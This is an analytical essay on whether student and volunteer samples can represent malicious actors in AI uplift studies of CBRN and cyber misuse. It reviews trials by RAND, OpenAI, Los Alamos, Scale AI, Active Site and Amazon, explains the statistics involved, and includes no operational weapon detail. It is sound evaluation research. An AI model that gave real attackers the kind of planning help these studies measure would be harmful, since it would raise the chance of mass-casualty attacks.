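# Whether volunteer and student samples can stand in for malicious actors in studies of AI misuse

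## What is an uplift study, and whom should its participants represent?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task compared with the other tools they could use. Some researchers use these studies to learn whether AI makes workers or pupils more productive. Safety researchers use them to learn whether a model would help someone plan or carry out serious harm, above all with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials, and AI companies use the results when they decide what safeguards a model needs. The participants in these misuse studies are students, members of professional networks and other volunteers, although the companies want to judge would-be attackers' chances of success.

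Organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several usages. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, quotes a definition of uplift as the effect of a model on human performance relative to existing tools such as internet search. Without that comparison, information a person could have found in a library would count as uplift from the model.

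### How the experiment works

In the simplest design, researchers recruit people and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group works on the task with internet access only, while the treatment group also has an AI model. Both groups have the same task, deadline and scoring, so the model is the only planned difference between them.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may also be more motivated or already better at the task. If researchers let participants pick their own tools, they could not separate the model's effect from these differences. Random assignment balances such traits across the two groups on average, including traits that nobody measured, but small groups can still differ by chance.

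The outcome can be a yes or no, such as whether a participant completed a laboratory procedure, or an expert's score for a written plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon staff and outside specialists, used scores. Technical experts rated each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and experts on terrorism and organised crime judged the practical side. None of them knew which plans a model had helped to write. A third group of participants planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, which let the researchers separate the model's help in writing a new plan from its help in improving an existing one.

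*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends another condition, in which the model does the task alone. If people with the model do no better than the model alone, they are mostly passing its output along. In that case, participants' patience or training should matter less to the result with the model, although those traits still determine how well the control group does.

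### Measuring the difference

Suppose, to take an invented example, that 200 student volunteers spend a day on a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. A random draw gives 100 of them an AI model. In the control group 10 people finish, and in the treatment group 15 do. The "risk" of finishing (epidemiologists usually apply the word to falling ill) is 10/100 = 0.10 without the model and 15/100 = 0.15 with it. Two summaries follow:

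- Risk difference: 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, or five more successes for every hundred people.
- Risk ratio: 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5, or half as many successes again.

Either the ratio or the difference can mislead on its own. A rise from 40 successes in 100 to 60 also gives a ratio of 1.5, but the difference is 20 in 100. A rise from 1 to 3 gives a ratio of 3 but a difference of only 2 in 100, so a reader who hears that a model "tripled" success also needs to know the starting rate.

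The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds, because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues, who propose the ratio as the main measure of uplift, treat it as infinite in that case and as a warning sign, on the grounds that the model has enabled someone to do what they could not do before. In a small study, that warning could easily be false. If one in five people like the participants could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would still contain no successes about 11 per cent of the time.

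The invented result could also be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk difference runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that helps nearly three times as much as the estimate suggests. Methodologists disagree about how strict the significance threshold should be. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a p-value below 0.005 before anyone makes a new causal claim about AI, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that enables an attacker to cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so they keep the usual 0.05 threshold and ask for samples large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95 per cent of the time. Their rule seems better for misuse studies, because the stricter one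 covers AI trials of every kind, and in most of those a missed effect does far less harm.

When the outcome is a score, researchers compare averages. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the gain passed a statistical test and reached a tenth of the scale (one point on an eleven-point scale). They required this both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

### Choosing stand-ins for attackers

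Researchers cannot draw a random sample of real attackers, because attackers are few and they hide. A researcher who did find one would have to report that person rather than enroll them in a study. The task needs a substitute as well. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that ethics and security rule out the harmful task itself, so participants work on a safer proxy, and performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task.

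Researchers therefore have to decide which traits of a threat actor (a person or group that seeks to cause serious harm) matter for the result, and recruit people who share them. They usually start with an actor class, the kind of threat actor a study should represent, defined by skill, resources and aims. AI companies name such classes in their safety frameworks, documents that set out which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards.

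These documents keep changing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces its threshold for biology and chemistry. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again because of a model's cyber capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and the wording on biology may change too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026 and has separate thresholds for known and for novel weapons. The wording below for Google DeepMind and for NIST, the American standards agency, follows a comparison of frameworks by Gupta and colleagues.

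| Framework | Actor class | Defining trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats | "Novice" actors: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Training |
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Training |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Money and training |
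| Amazon | Non-subject-matter expert | Training |
| Google DeepMind | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Resources |
| NIST | Lone actor | Number of people |

Anthropic's lower threshold uses the same phrase about basic technical backgrounds as an earlier policy, but the phrase now applies only to chemical and biological weapons rather than to all CBRN weapons. The threshold for novel weapons has changed more, and Anthropic (2026) revised it in May. Undergraduates cannot represent the team that this threshold describes, though they may be informative about the lower one.

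Even the classes defined by training cover different people. Gupta and colleagues turned Amazon's phrase into a recruitment rule by setting coursework requirements for each field. For chemistry, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in the subject or a related one, but could not have completed a major or minor in chemistry. Someone with a bachelor's degree in chemistry therefore fits Anthropic's class but not Amazon's. For the nuclear scenario, which centered on smuggling material, the study set no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science.

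Gupta and colleagues justify the floor on participants' expertise by arguing that a person with no technical education could not act on a model's instructions. This is a reasonable guess, but it is part of what an uplift study might test, and a better model could make it wrong. Their first reason for the ceiling is that experts would combine existing skill with the model's help and so inflate the measured effect. This is doubtful in a randomised study, where existing skill raises the scores of both groups and so cancels out in the comparison. Their second, stronger reason is that most frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, a group that does not include experts.

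The frameworks also imply different control groups. OpenAI's threshold compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's baseline, according to Gupta and colleagues, includes existing AI alongside textbooks and the internet. A volunteer with a search engine in 2026 matches none of these baselines exactly, and search results now often contain AI-written text.

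A second-year biology student can fully meet OpenAI's definition of a novice, which concerns only education. The definition does not mention whether the person wants to hurt anyone, would risk prison, would keep going for months after a failure, or has anywhere to work. OpenAI does treat having somewhere to work as important. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. A study that supplies the bench and the reagents has removed that barrier for its participants.

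Students are also attractive as participants because they are easy to recruit at universities. A group chosen because it is easy to reach is called a convenience sample. Such a sample may still suit the question if the traits that made people easy to reach don't affect how much a model helps them. *Principles and Guidelines* lists heavy reliance on convenience samples among the threats to a trial's wider relevance. It recommends that researchers define the target population separately from the sample and report how well the two match in expertise in the field and familiarity with AI. Researchers can easily ask about both traits on a registration form. Motive is harder to ask about, but it matters more in a misuse study than in a study of office work.

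### What random assignment can and cannot secure

A study's internal validity is how well it supports the claim that the model caused the difference between the groups. Its external validity is how well its result holds for people and settings outside the study. *Principles and Guidelines* takes both terms from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's standard textbook on experiments.

Random assignment supports internal validity because participants' characteristics don't determine who gets the model. But internal validity can still be weakened if someone in the control group opens a chatbot on a phone, participants drop out of one group faster than the other, or a company updates its model halfway through the study. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore tells researchers to track what participants actually use and to keep the model version constant.

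Random assignment does not ensure external validity, because it takes place after the volunteers have answered the advertisement. Whatever separates them from attackers is present in both groups. Those traits therefore cannot cause the difference between the groups, but they can affect its size. If a model mainly helps people who will try a failed step a fifth time, a study of people who stop after the second attempt will find little uplift, even if its internal validity is perfect. Recruiting twenty thousand students instead of two hundred would not help, because the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what the model does for students.

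*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating a result no more broadly than the design allows. In the invented example, the statement would be that among 200 student volunteers, assignment to the model raised the share who finished the procedure by an estimated five percentage points (95 per cent interval −4 to 14), compared with internet access alone, over one day. To extend this result to attackers, a researcher needs evidence about how they differ from the volunteers and whether those differences change what a model can do for them.

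## Who has taken part so far, and how were they found?

Researchers have mostly tested people they could reach through work or a university. Their participants include biologists with doctorates, employees of an American weapons laboratory, hourly-paid staff with degrees in film and English, and several hundred students. Most of the studies concern biology, and their main results range from no detectable help to a fourfold improvement. The tasks and models also differed between studies, so differences in who took part may not explain that range.

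### Planning exercises with early chatbots

The two oldest studies tested models from 2023, so their results are outdated as a measure of what AI can do. They are still useful as examples of how researchers choose stand-ins for attackers.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, gave cells of three researchers seven weeks to plan an attack on behalf of a fictional group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. The RAND team suggested that each cell include a strategist, at least one member with relevant biology experience and one who knew language models. Participants didn't need a security clearance. Some knew little about past biological plots, which the organisers accepted because they wanted to see whether a model could supply that knowledge.

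Twelve cells followed this pattern. In each of four scenarios, one cell had only the internet and two also had a language model. RAND then added three unusual cells to one scenario. Two were made up of people with operational experience but little background in biology or language models. The third was made up of people who knew language models very well but had no experience of biology or operations.

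RAND added these cells to learn whether a model helps some kinds of people more than others, but it could not find out because all three had a model. If a cell without biologists wrote a weak plan, RAND had no similar cell with only the internet to compare it with, so it could not tell whether the model had helped a great deal or not at all.

Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9, separately for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 therefore received 3, where an ordinary average would give 5. This is reasonable because an attack needs both kinds of competence, but it sharply lowers the score of a team with one serious gap in its skills.

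Plans from cells with a model were not significantly more viable than plans from cells without one. Mouton and colleagues suspected that differences in the cells' backgrounds, skills and focus mattered much more than access to a model. This is plausible because only four cells worked without a model, so one exceptionally good or bad cell could shift the baseline. For the same reason, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from using a model.

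OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that tested individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All were US citizens or permanent residents and had passed a criminal background check. Within each group, a random half could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Each person completed five written tasks, one for each stage of an imagined weapons project. Graders marked the answers on ten-point scales without knowing which group they came from.

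With the model, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although the company notes that a test of total accuracy alone would have been significant. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects.

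The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the software, including the fact that experts appear to gain more than three times as much accuracy from a model as students do.

The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. OpenAI attributed this to how it recruited them, and it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare them with the experts. The requirement of "at least one university course" had no upper limit, so people with far more training than a typical undergraduate could qualify. About half of the students used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts, though OpenAI found no effect of this experience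 on accuracy.

### Ten employees in a real laboratory

Someone who can write a good answer about laboratory work may not be able to do it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) therefore compared how people performed in the laboratory with and without AI. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American weapons laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. The task was a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria, and each person could try it twice.

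Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt. That makes four with the model and two without it, although the paper gives the second total as three.

If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of at least three to one in its favour about 26 per cent of the time. This assumes that the same four people would have finished the first attempt in either group. Those four successes could fall among the ten people in 210 ways, and in 55 of them at least three land in the model group.

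Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so some of the control group's successes were partly due to a human expert. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves warn against treating the control group's success as an accurate measure of what people can do without AI.

They conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because people vary too much in aptitude, psychological disposition and motivation. They would prefer a detailed record of where each person succeeds or fails. This is sensible for a study of ten people, but it is not a good argument against larger trials, in which random assignment would even out most of these differences. Random assignment can't, however, give laboratory employees the motives of an attacker.

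Companies have relied on similarly small groups. Gupta and colleagues list three trials by Anthropic in their survey of earlier work. In 2024 the company tested 30 experts and found no significant uplift, and in 2025 it found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory trial with eight people. Another 2025 trial, with eight to ten people in each condition, produced uplift ratios of 2.53 for the model Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's findings contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

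That decision is defensible if, as OpenAI argued in 2024, missing a dangerous model could do far more harm than a false alarm. But with only eight people in a group, one unusually able participant can change a ratio substantially. Such a trial can justify caution about a model without showing which kinds of people the model helps.

### A large gain on paper and none at the bench

Two 2026 studies tested models from about the same period on people their authors call novices. One found a large improvement, and the other found no significant difference in its main outcome.

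Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, studied 57 people. The researchers classed ten of them as non-STEM, meaning from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Most of the ten had degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology, but the group also included a computer science student and someone specialising in neuroscience. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. All described themselves as novices in biology.

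The paper gives few details about recruitment. It thanks Scale's red team and engineering volunteers, and it describes most of the people who did the written tasks as in-person staff paid by the hour. Some participants had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them, so although they may have been beginners in biology, they were not new to the tool being tested.

The ten people in the non-STEM group did some tasks with models and others without, so each served as their own comparison. The other 47 stayed in one condition, and most did a single programming task. The questions came from eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

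Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but the accuracies they give in the same passage are just over 17 per cent with models and about 5 per cent without, a ratio of about 3.4. The 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, since the interval around it (2.63 to 6.87) is an interval for odds. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so they are 17/83 (about 0.205) with models and 5/95 (about 0.053) without. The first figure is 3.9 times the second, and rounding in the two percentages can account for the remaining difference from 4.16. For comparison with a study that reports risk ratios, the appropriate figure is around 3.5.

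The written part of the result comes from only ten people. The numbers of questions and participants in the paper's appendix imply that they gave nearly 400 answers in total. These answers can show fairly precisely how the ten people performed with and without models, but they reveal much less about how the benefit would vary across a larger population, because extra answers from the same person don't increase the number of people studied.

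The participants also made imperfect use of the models. On most of the question sets, the best model working alone scored higher than people working with models. On one set, LAB-Bench, models alone scored 0.605 and people with models scored 0.422. So the study partly measured how well its participants could use a chatbot and when they chose to trust it.

The other study, the largest of its kind, took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran it for the research organisation Active Site and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They advertised around Boston at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be adults with enough English to follow written instructions and no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the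 relevant laboratory techniques.

Participants also had to be free for the whole study, which ran for eight weeks, four hours every weekday. This requirement probably shaped the sample as much as the advertisements did, since students on their summer break can meet it more easily than people with full-time jobs. Of the 153 participants, 81 per cent were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. Participants received an hourly wage, and a bonus if they completed the study.

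"Novice" in this study means someone with little hands-on laboratory experience. That could have included a computational biologist with a doctorate and would have included Zhang and colleagues' film graduate, but not a laboratory technician without a degree. People with such different knowledge of biology might use a model quite differently, although Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on prior biology experience in the one task where they checked.

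All 153 participants first received four hours of training in using language models. They were then randomly assigned to two groups, 77 with access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 with only the internet. Each person worked alone on five laboratory procedures that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using safe substitute materials. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

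The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three procedures. Four people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with access to a model either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Romero-Severson and colleagues had recommended choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, to leave room for a model to help. The Boston trial shows the risk in that advice. If people with a model almost always fail too, researchers can't tell a useless model from one that helps people complete part of the task.

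There were signs that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, the easiest of the three core procedures, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the procedures into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this pooled analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

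AI appeared to help Scale's staff but not the Boston students, and the difference in tasks is a more likely explanation than any difference between the two groups of novices. People in both studies had access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but Zhang and colleagues asked for answers that a model could often produce by itself, while Hong and colleagues asked for living cells and working samples.

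### Did the volunteers fail, or did the advice?

When about 95 per cent of volunteers fail to complete the core work, the cause may be the volunteers themselves. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and struggle to put into words. The students may have lacked this skill, and a determined attacker might work to acquire it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) complicates this explanation. It reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the Boston participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on one of the three core procedures. Participants had to choose materials from a list, choose a method and carry it out by hand. A language model should be able to help with the first two steps, which need only a computer.

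The original records suggested that it had. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong's team counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed, which made it look as though most had received good advice and then failed at the bench. But many participants had requested several items, of which the right ones were only a part. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their final attempt, and their counts divide the 77 as follows:

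- 17 never requested any materials.
- 27 used the wrong materials.
- 4 used the right materials with the wrong method.
- 17 made the right choices but did not succeed at the bench.
- 12 succeeded.

The original success rate was 21 per cent, or 12 of the 56 people who seemed to have the right materials. The new rate is 41 per cent, or 12 of the 29 who had both the right materials and the right method. Of the 65 people who failed, 31 made mistakes with materials or method, and only 17 clearly failed at the manual stage.

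Rodriguez and colleagues attribute many of the wrong choices to bad advice from the models. If they are right, the low success rate is weaker evidence that the students were an unsuitable sample, because a real attacker using the same models in the summer of 2025 would have received much of the same advice, however motivated he was.

The outcome still depended partly on the participants. The reanalysis found that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do, so a person who asked better questions would have received better answers. Hong and colleagues also note that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. A trained biologist might have spotted the wrong materials before using them. The Boston result could therefore be too low for an actor class that includes someone with real training, because of that person's ability to check a model's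 work rather than their manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 per cent as the highest success rate that could be expected if everyone had been given the right materials. The rate might have been lower, because the 29 people who chose correctly may have been more capable than the 27 who used the wrong materials, and so better at the bench too. The counts also cover only people who had a model. To estimate how much the errors reduced uplift, we would need to know how often people with only the internet made the same mistakes.

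The reanalysis makes the age of the models a more pressing problem than the age or occupation of the participants. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This will remain uncertain until someone runs such a trial, because participants with better advice may still fail at the manual work. But if the same Boston students repeated the study with current models and did much better, the result would have changed even though the sample had not.

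### Recruiting people within a band of skill

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the largest study here by number of participants, and the only one that covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon separately. Gupta and colleagues recruited people, whom the paper calls "red teams", through professors and other specialists, public mailing lists for students and faculty, and social media. More than 7,000 invitations led to 527 participants, although the group sizes listed in the paper add up to 531.

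OpenAI set only a minimum level of background for its students, but Gupta and colleagues also set a maximum. For biology, participants needed to have completed at least one college course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science. Anatomy, nutrition and ecology did not count. They could be studying for a biology degree but could not have finished a major or minor in the subject. For the radiological scenario, they needed at least one course that covered radiation, and the most advanced could be partway through a physics degree with some nuclear or radiological coursework. At the upper limit in both biology and chemistry, experience from a job or hobby could stand in for study.

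The authors doubt that untrained people could act on a model's instructions. They also argue that such people would face obstacles at every stage of a plot, so even a very capable model would add little risk. They make an exception for the nuclear scenario because it concerns smuggling, which universities don't teach, so having taken one physics course gives a person no real advantage.

This reasoning fits poorly with what the study measures, because participants only had to write plans, and being unable to carry out the instructions would not have affected their scores. Zhang and colleagues also found large gains on written work among people with degrees in subjects like English and film, most of whom would probably have fallen below Amazon's minimum for biology. Keeping the study close to the actor class that Amazon had defined is a good enough reason to exclude untrained people, but their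 exclusion does not show that the model would fail to help them.

In each domain, some participants planned with the model and others with only a search engine, in a six-hour session. Each took the viewpoint of a fictional attacker whose life story the researchers supplied. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, by their own definition, only in the radiological domain. In chemistry, the model improved some operational parts of existing plans but not the science, and in biology and nuclear smuggling they found no material uplift.

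The contrast between domains has at least three possible explanations. Gupta and colleagues assigned people to a domain according to what they had studied, so people who had taken courses on radiation wrote the radiological plans, and people who had taken life science courses wrote the biological ones. The model may have been better at radiological questions or more useful to people with that kind of training, or the radiological scenario may have left more room for improvement. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have had to give the same people, or random samples of them, more than one scenario.

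In the same study, specialists judged the instruction in model-assisted plans to be at expert level in 69 per cent of cases in chemistry and 68 per cent in the radiological domain, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over the internet. A model can give expert-level instruction and still add little if people of the same background can find what they need without it.

The results come from a pre-release model. Amazon changed the model after the trial and reports that it no longer crossed the thresholds when the company retested it.

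### A single novice in cybersecurity

There is little evidence from volunteers in computer security, although they should be easy to find. Many people enter "capture the flag" contests for fun, solving puzzles by breaking into systems built for the purpose. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one novice over almost a year. The novice used an open-source AI tool on five challenges from the previous year's competition, and the researchers compared the outcome with the performance of 29 people who had competed in it.

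This design can show a good deal about how one beginner learns, but it can't be used to estimate uplift. Nobody assigned the AI tool at random, and access to it wasn't the only difference between the novice and the 29 contestants. Months of attention to a research project might improve anyone's performance, and the contestants had chosen to enter a competition, so they were probably keener than most beginners. A randomised trial with a few dozen such volunteers would be a modest and useful start.

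The table below compares the main biology and CBRN studies. They use different outcome measures, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | Participants and recruitment | Comparison | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues | Researchers with relevant experience, in 15 cells of three | Written attack plans, with or without one of two models | No significant difference |
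| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, all US residents with background checks | Five written tasks, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience | Three-day bench task, with or without ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 on the first attempt |
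| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices, including hourly staff and engineering volunteers | Written and programming tasks, with or without several models | Accuracy about 17% against 5% (odds ratio 4.16) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates | Eight weeks of bench tasks, with or without several models | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core sequence, not significant |
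| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited coursework, from university lists, professors' contacts and social media | Written CBRN plans, with or without a pre-release model | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |

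## When does a result from one group hold for another?

Student volunteers can differ from attackers in many ways and still give an accurate estimate of uplift. The estimate is wrong only if the two groups differ in an effect modifier, a trait that changes how much a model helps a person. A trait that raises or lowers performance by the same amount with or without a model does not affect the estimate.

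Suppose that people with laboratory training complete a procedure 20 per cent of the time without a model and 23 per cent with one, while people without training go from 6 to 9 per cent. Trained people perform much better, but both groups gain three percentage points. A study would therefore find an uplift of three points whatever proportion of its participants were trained.

The model multiplies the success rate by 1.15 for trained people and by 1.5 for untrained people, so training changes the ratio even though it does not change the difference. If two groups start with different success rates and the model helps both, at least one of these measures must differ between them. A claim that some trait "does not change the effect" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher names the measure. For misuse, the difference is usually the better choice because multiplying it by the number of attackers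 gives the expected number of extra successes.

### Adjusting a sample to match its target

If researchers know how much a model helps each type of person, they can calculate the uplift for any population from the mix of types in it:

Uplift in the target = Σₓ (uplift for type x) × (share of type x in the target)

The symbol Σₓ means adding up the products for all the types. This calculation is called reweighting because it gives each type its weight in the target instead of its weight in the sample.

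The calculation depends on two conditions. First, every type of person in the target group must also appear in the sample (overlap), since otherwise nobody has measured the uplift for that type. Second, a volunteer and an attacker of the same type must gain equally from the model. They won't if they differ in a trait that affects the gain and that the researchers did not record (an unmeasured modifier).

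As an example with invented figures, suppose that 5 per cent of a student sample are persistent, compared with 60 per cent of the attackers the study is meant to represent.

| Group | Success without a model | Success with a model | Uplift | Risk ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less persistent people | 6% | 9% | 3 points | 1.5 |
| Persistent people | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Sample (5% persistent) | 6.7% | 11.05% | 4.35 points | 1.65 |
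| Target (60% persistent) | 14.4% | 33.6% | 19.2 points | 2.33 |

Suppose a study's sample and its target population contain the same two types of people, and a model gives one type 3 points of uplift and the other 30. If the second type makes up 5% of the sample and 60% of the target, the average uplift is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.35 points in the sample and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 30 = 19.2 points in the target. The study would report less than a quarter of the target's uplift, even though each type responds to the model in the same way in both populations.

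To get the ratio for the target group, the researcher has to reweight the success rates with and without the model separately, then divide the first by the second, which gives 2.33. Averaging the ratios 1.5 and 2.5 by the target group's shares gives 2.1, which is wrong.

Reweighting also reduces precision. In a study of 200 students, only ten would be persistent, five in each arm, and those ten would largely determine the reweighted estimate. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent interval around the 19.2 points would run from −15 to +53. The unadjusted estimate would be more precise, with a margin of about 8 points either way, but it would apply to the wrong population.

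The formula also requires the target group's mix, and there is no census of would-be attackers to supply it. In this example the uplift is 3 + 27s points, where s is the persistent share, so a researcher who knew nothing about s could still say that the uplift is between 3 and 30 points. Reporting that range is more honest than picking a share and reporting a single number.

Because of unmeasured modifiers, results from volunteers can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose that persistent attackers avoid asking a chatbot direct questions, for fear that the company will report them, and so gain 10 points, while persistent volunteers gain 30. Reweighting by persistence would still give 19.2 points, but the true figure would be 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.2.

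### When a type of person is missing

Now suppose no persistent people volunteer. The measured uplift is 3 points, and reweighting fails because the weight for persistent people would be their share of the target group divided by their share of the sample, or 0.6 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

The researcher can still work out bounds. The uplift for persistent people must be between −100 and 100 points, so the uplift in the target must be between −58.8 and 61.2. If the researcher assumes that the model never makes anyone less likely to succeed, the lower limit rises to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. If another source shows that persistent people succeed 20 per cent of the time without a model, they can gain at most 80 points, and the upper limit falls to 49.2. This range includes the true value of 19.2, but it is wide enough to include values that would either reassure or alarm a company.

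To get a single estimate for people missing from the sample, the researcher has to assume something about them, for example that a trend among the participants continues beyond them. Standard statistical software will calculate such an estimate even if no participant resembles the target group, so readers need to check who was in the sample. This is a serious problem for misuse studies if the wish to cause harm itself changes the effect being measured, because a sample of ordinary volunteers, however large, would then include no one comparable to attackers.

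### The argument over student samples

Social scientists have argued for decades about whether findings from students hold for other people. In 1986 the psychologist David Sears published a widely cited warning that his field relied on a "narrow data base" of college sophomores. Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, point out that his argument was conceptual and that he offered no evidence that using students creates problems.

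In *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research*, Peterson (2001) used 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, to compare students with other adults on 65 behavioural and psychological relationships. According to the Association for Psychological Science, nearly one in five of the relationships may run in a different direction for students, and in 29 per cent one group's effect was at least twice the size of the other's. However, some of the gap may be due to different procedures, because the pooled results for students and for adults can come from different experiments. A weak effect can also change direction by chance.

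In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues extended the complaint about student samples to samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. The concern is reasonable for uplift studies too, since an attacker who works in another language, or in a country where the leading models are unavailable, might get less help from them than a student in Boston.

Druckman and Kam defend student samples with what amounts to the rule about effect modifiers. They argue that using students limits a conclusion only if some feature of students changes the causal relationship being studied. Their simulations led them to think this happens in relatively few situations, so they would place the burden of proof on critics of student samples.

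They also argue that critics worry too much about people and too little about settings. In one set of experiments they describe, political messages had much weaker effects once participants could choose whether to receive them. Something similar could happen with AI, since Hong and colleagues gave one group the models in the Boston trial, whereas an attacker has to decide to consult one.

This defence is weakest for misuse research because it places the burden of proof on critics. Druckman and Kam note that some experiments test a theory while others inform policymakers, and that a theory test need not match life outside the laboratory. Uplift studies inform decisions about safeguards, so the match matters. Critics can also name in advance traits that could plausibly change the result. Anyone who generalises from students to attackers should therefore have to supply evidence that the result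 holds for attackers.

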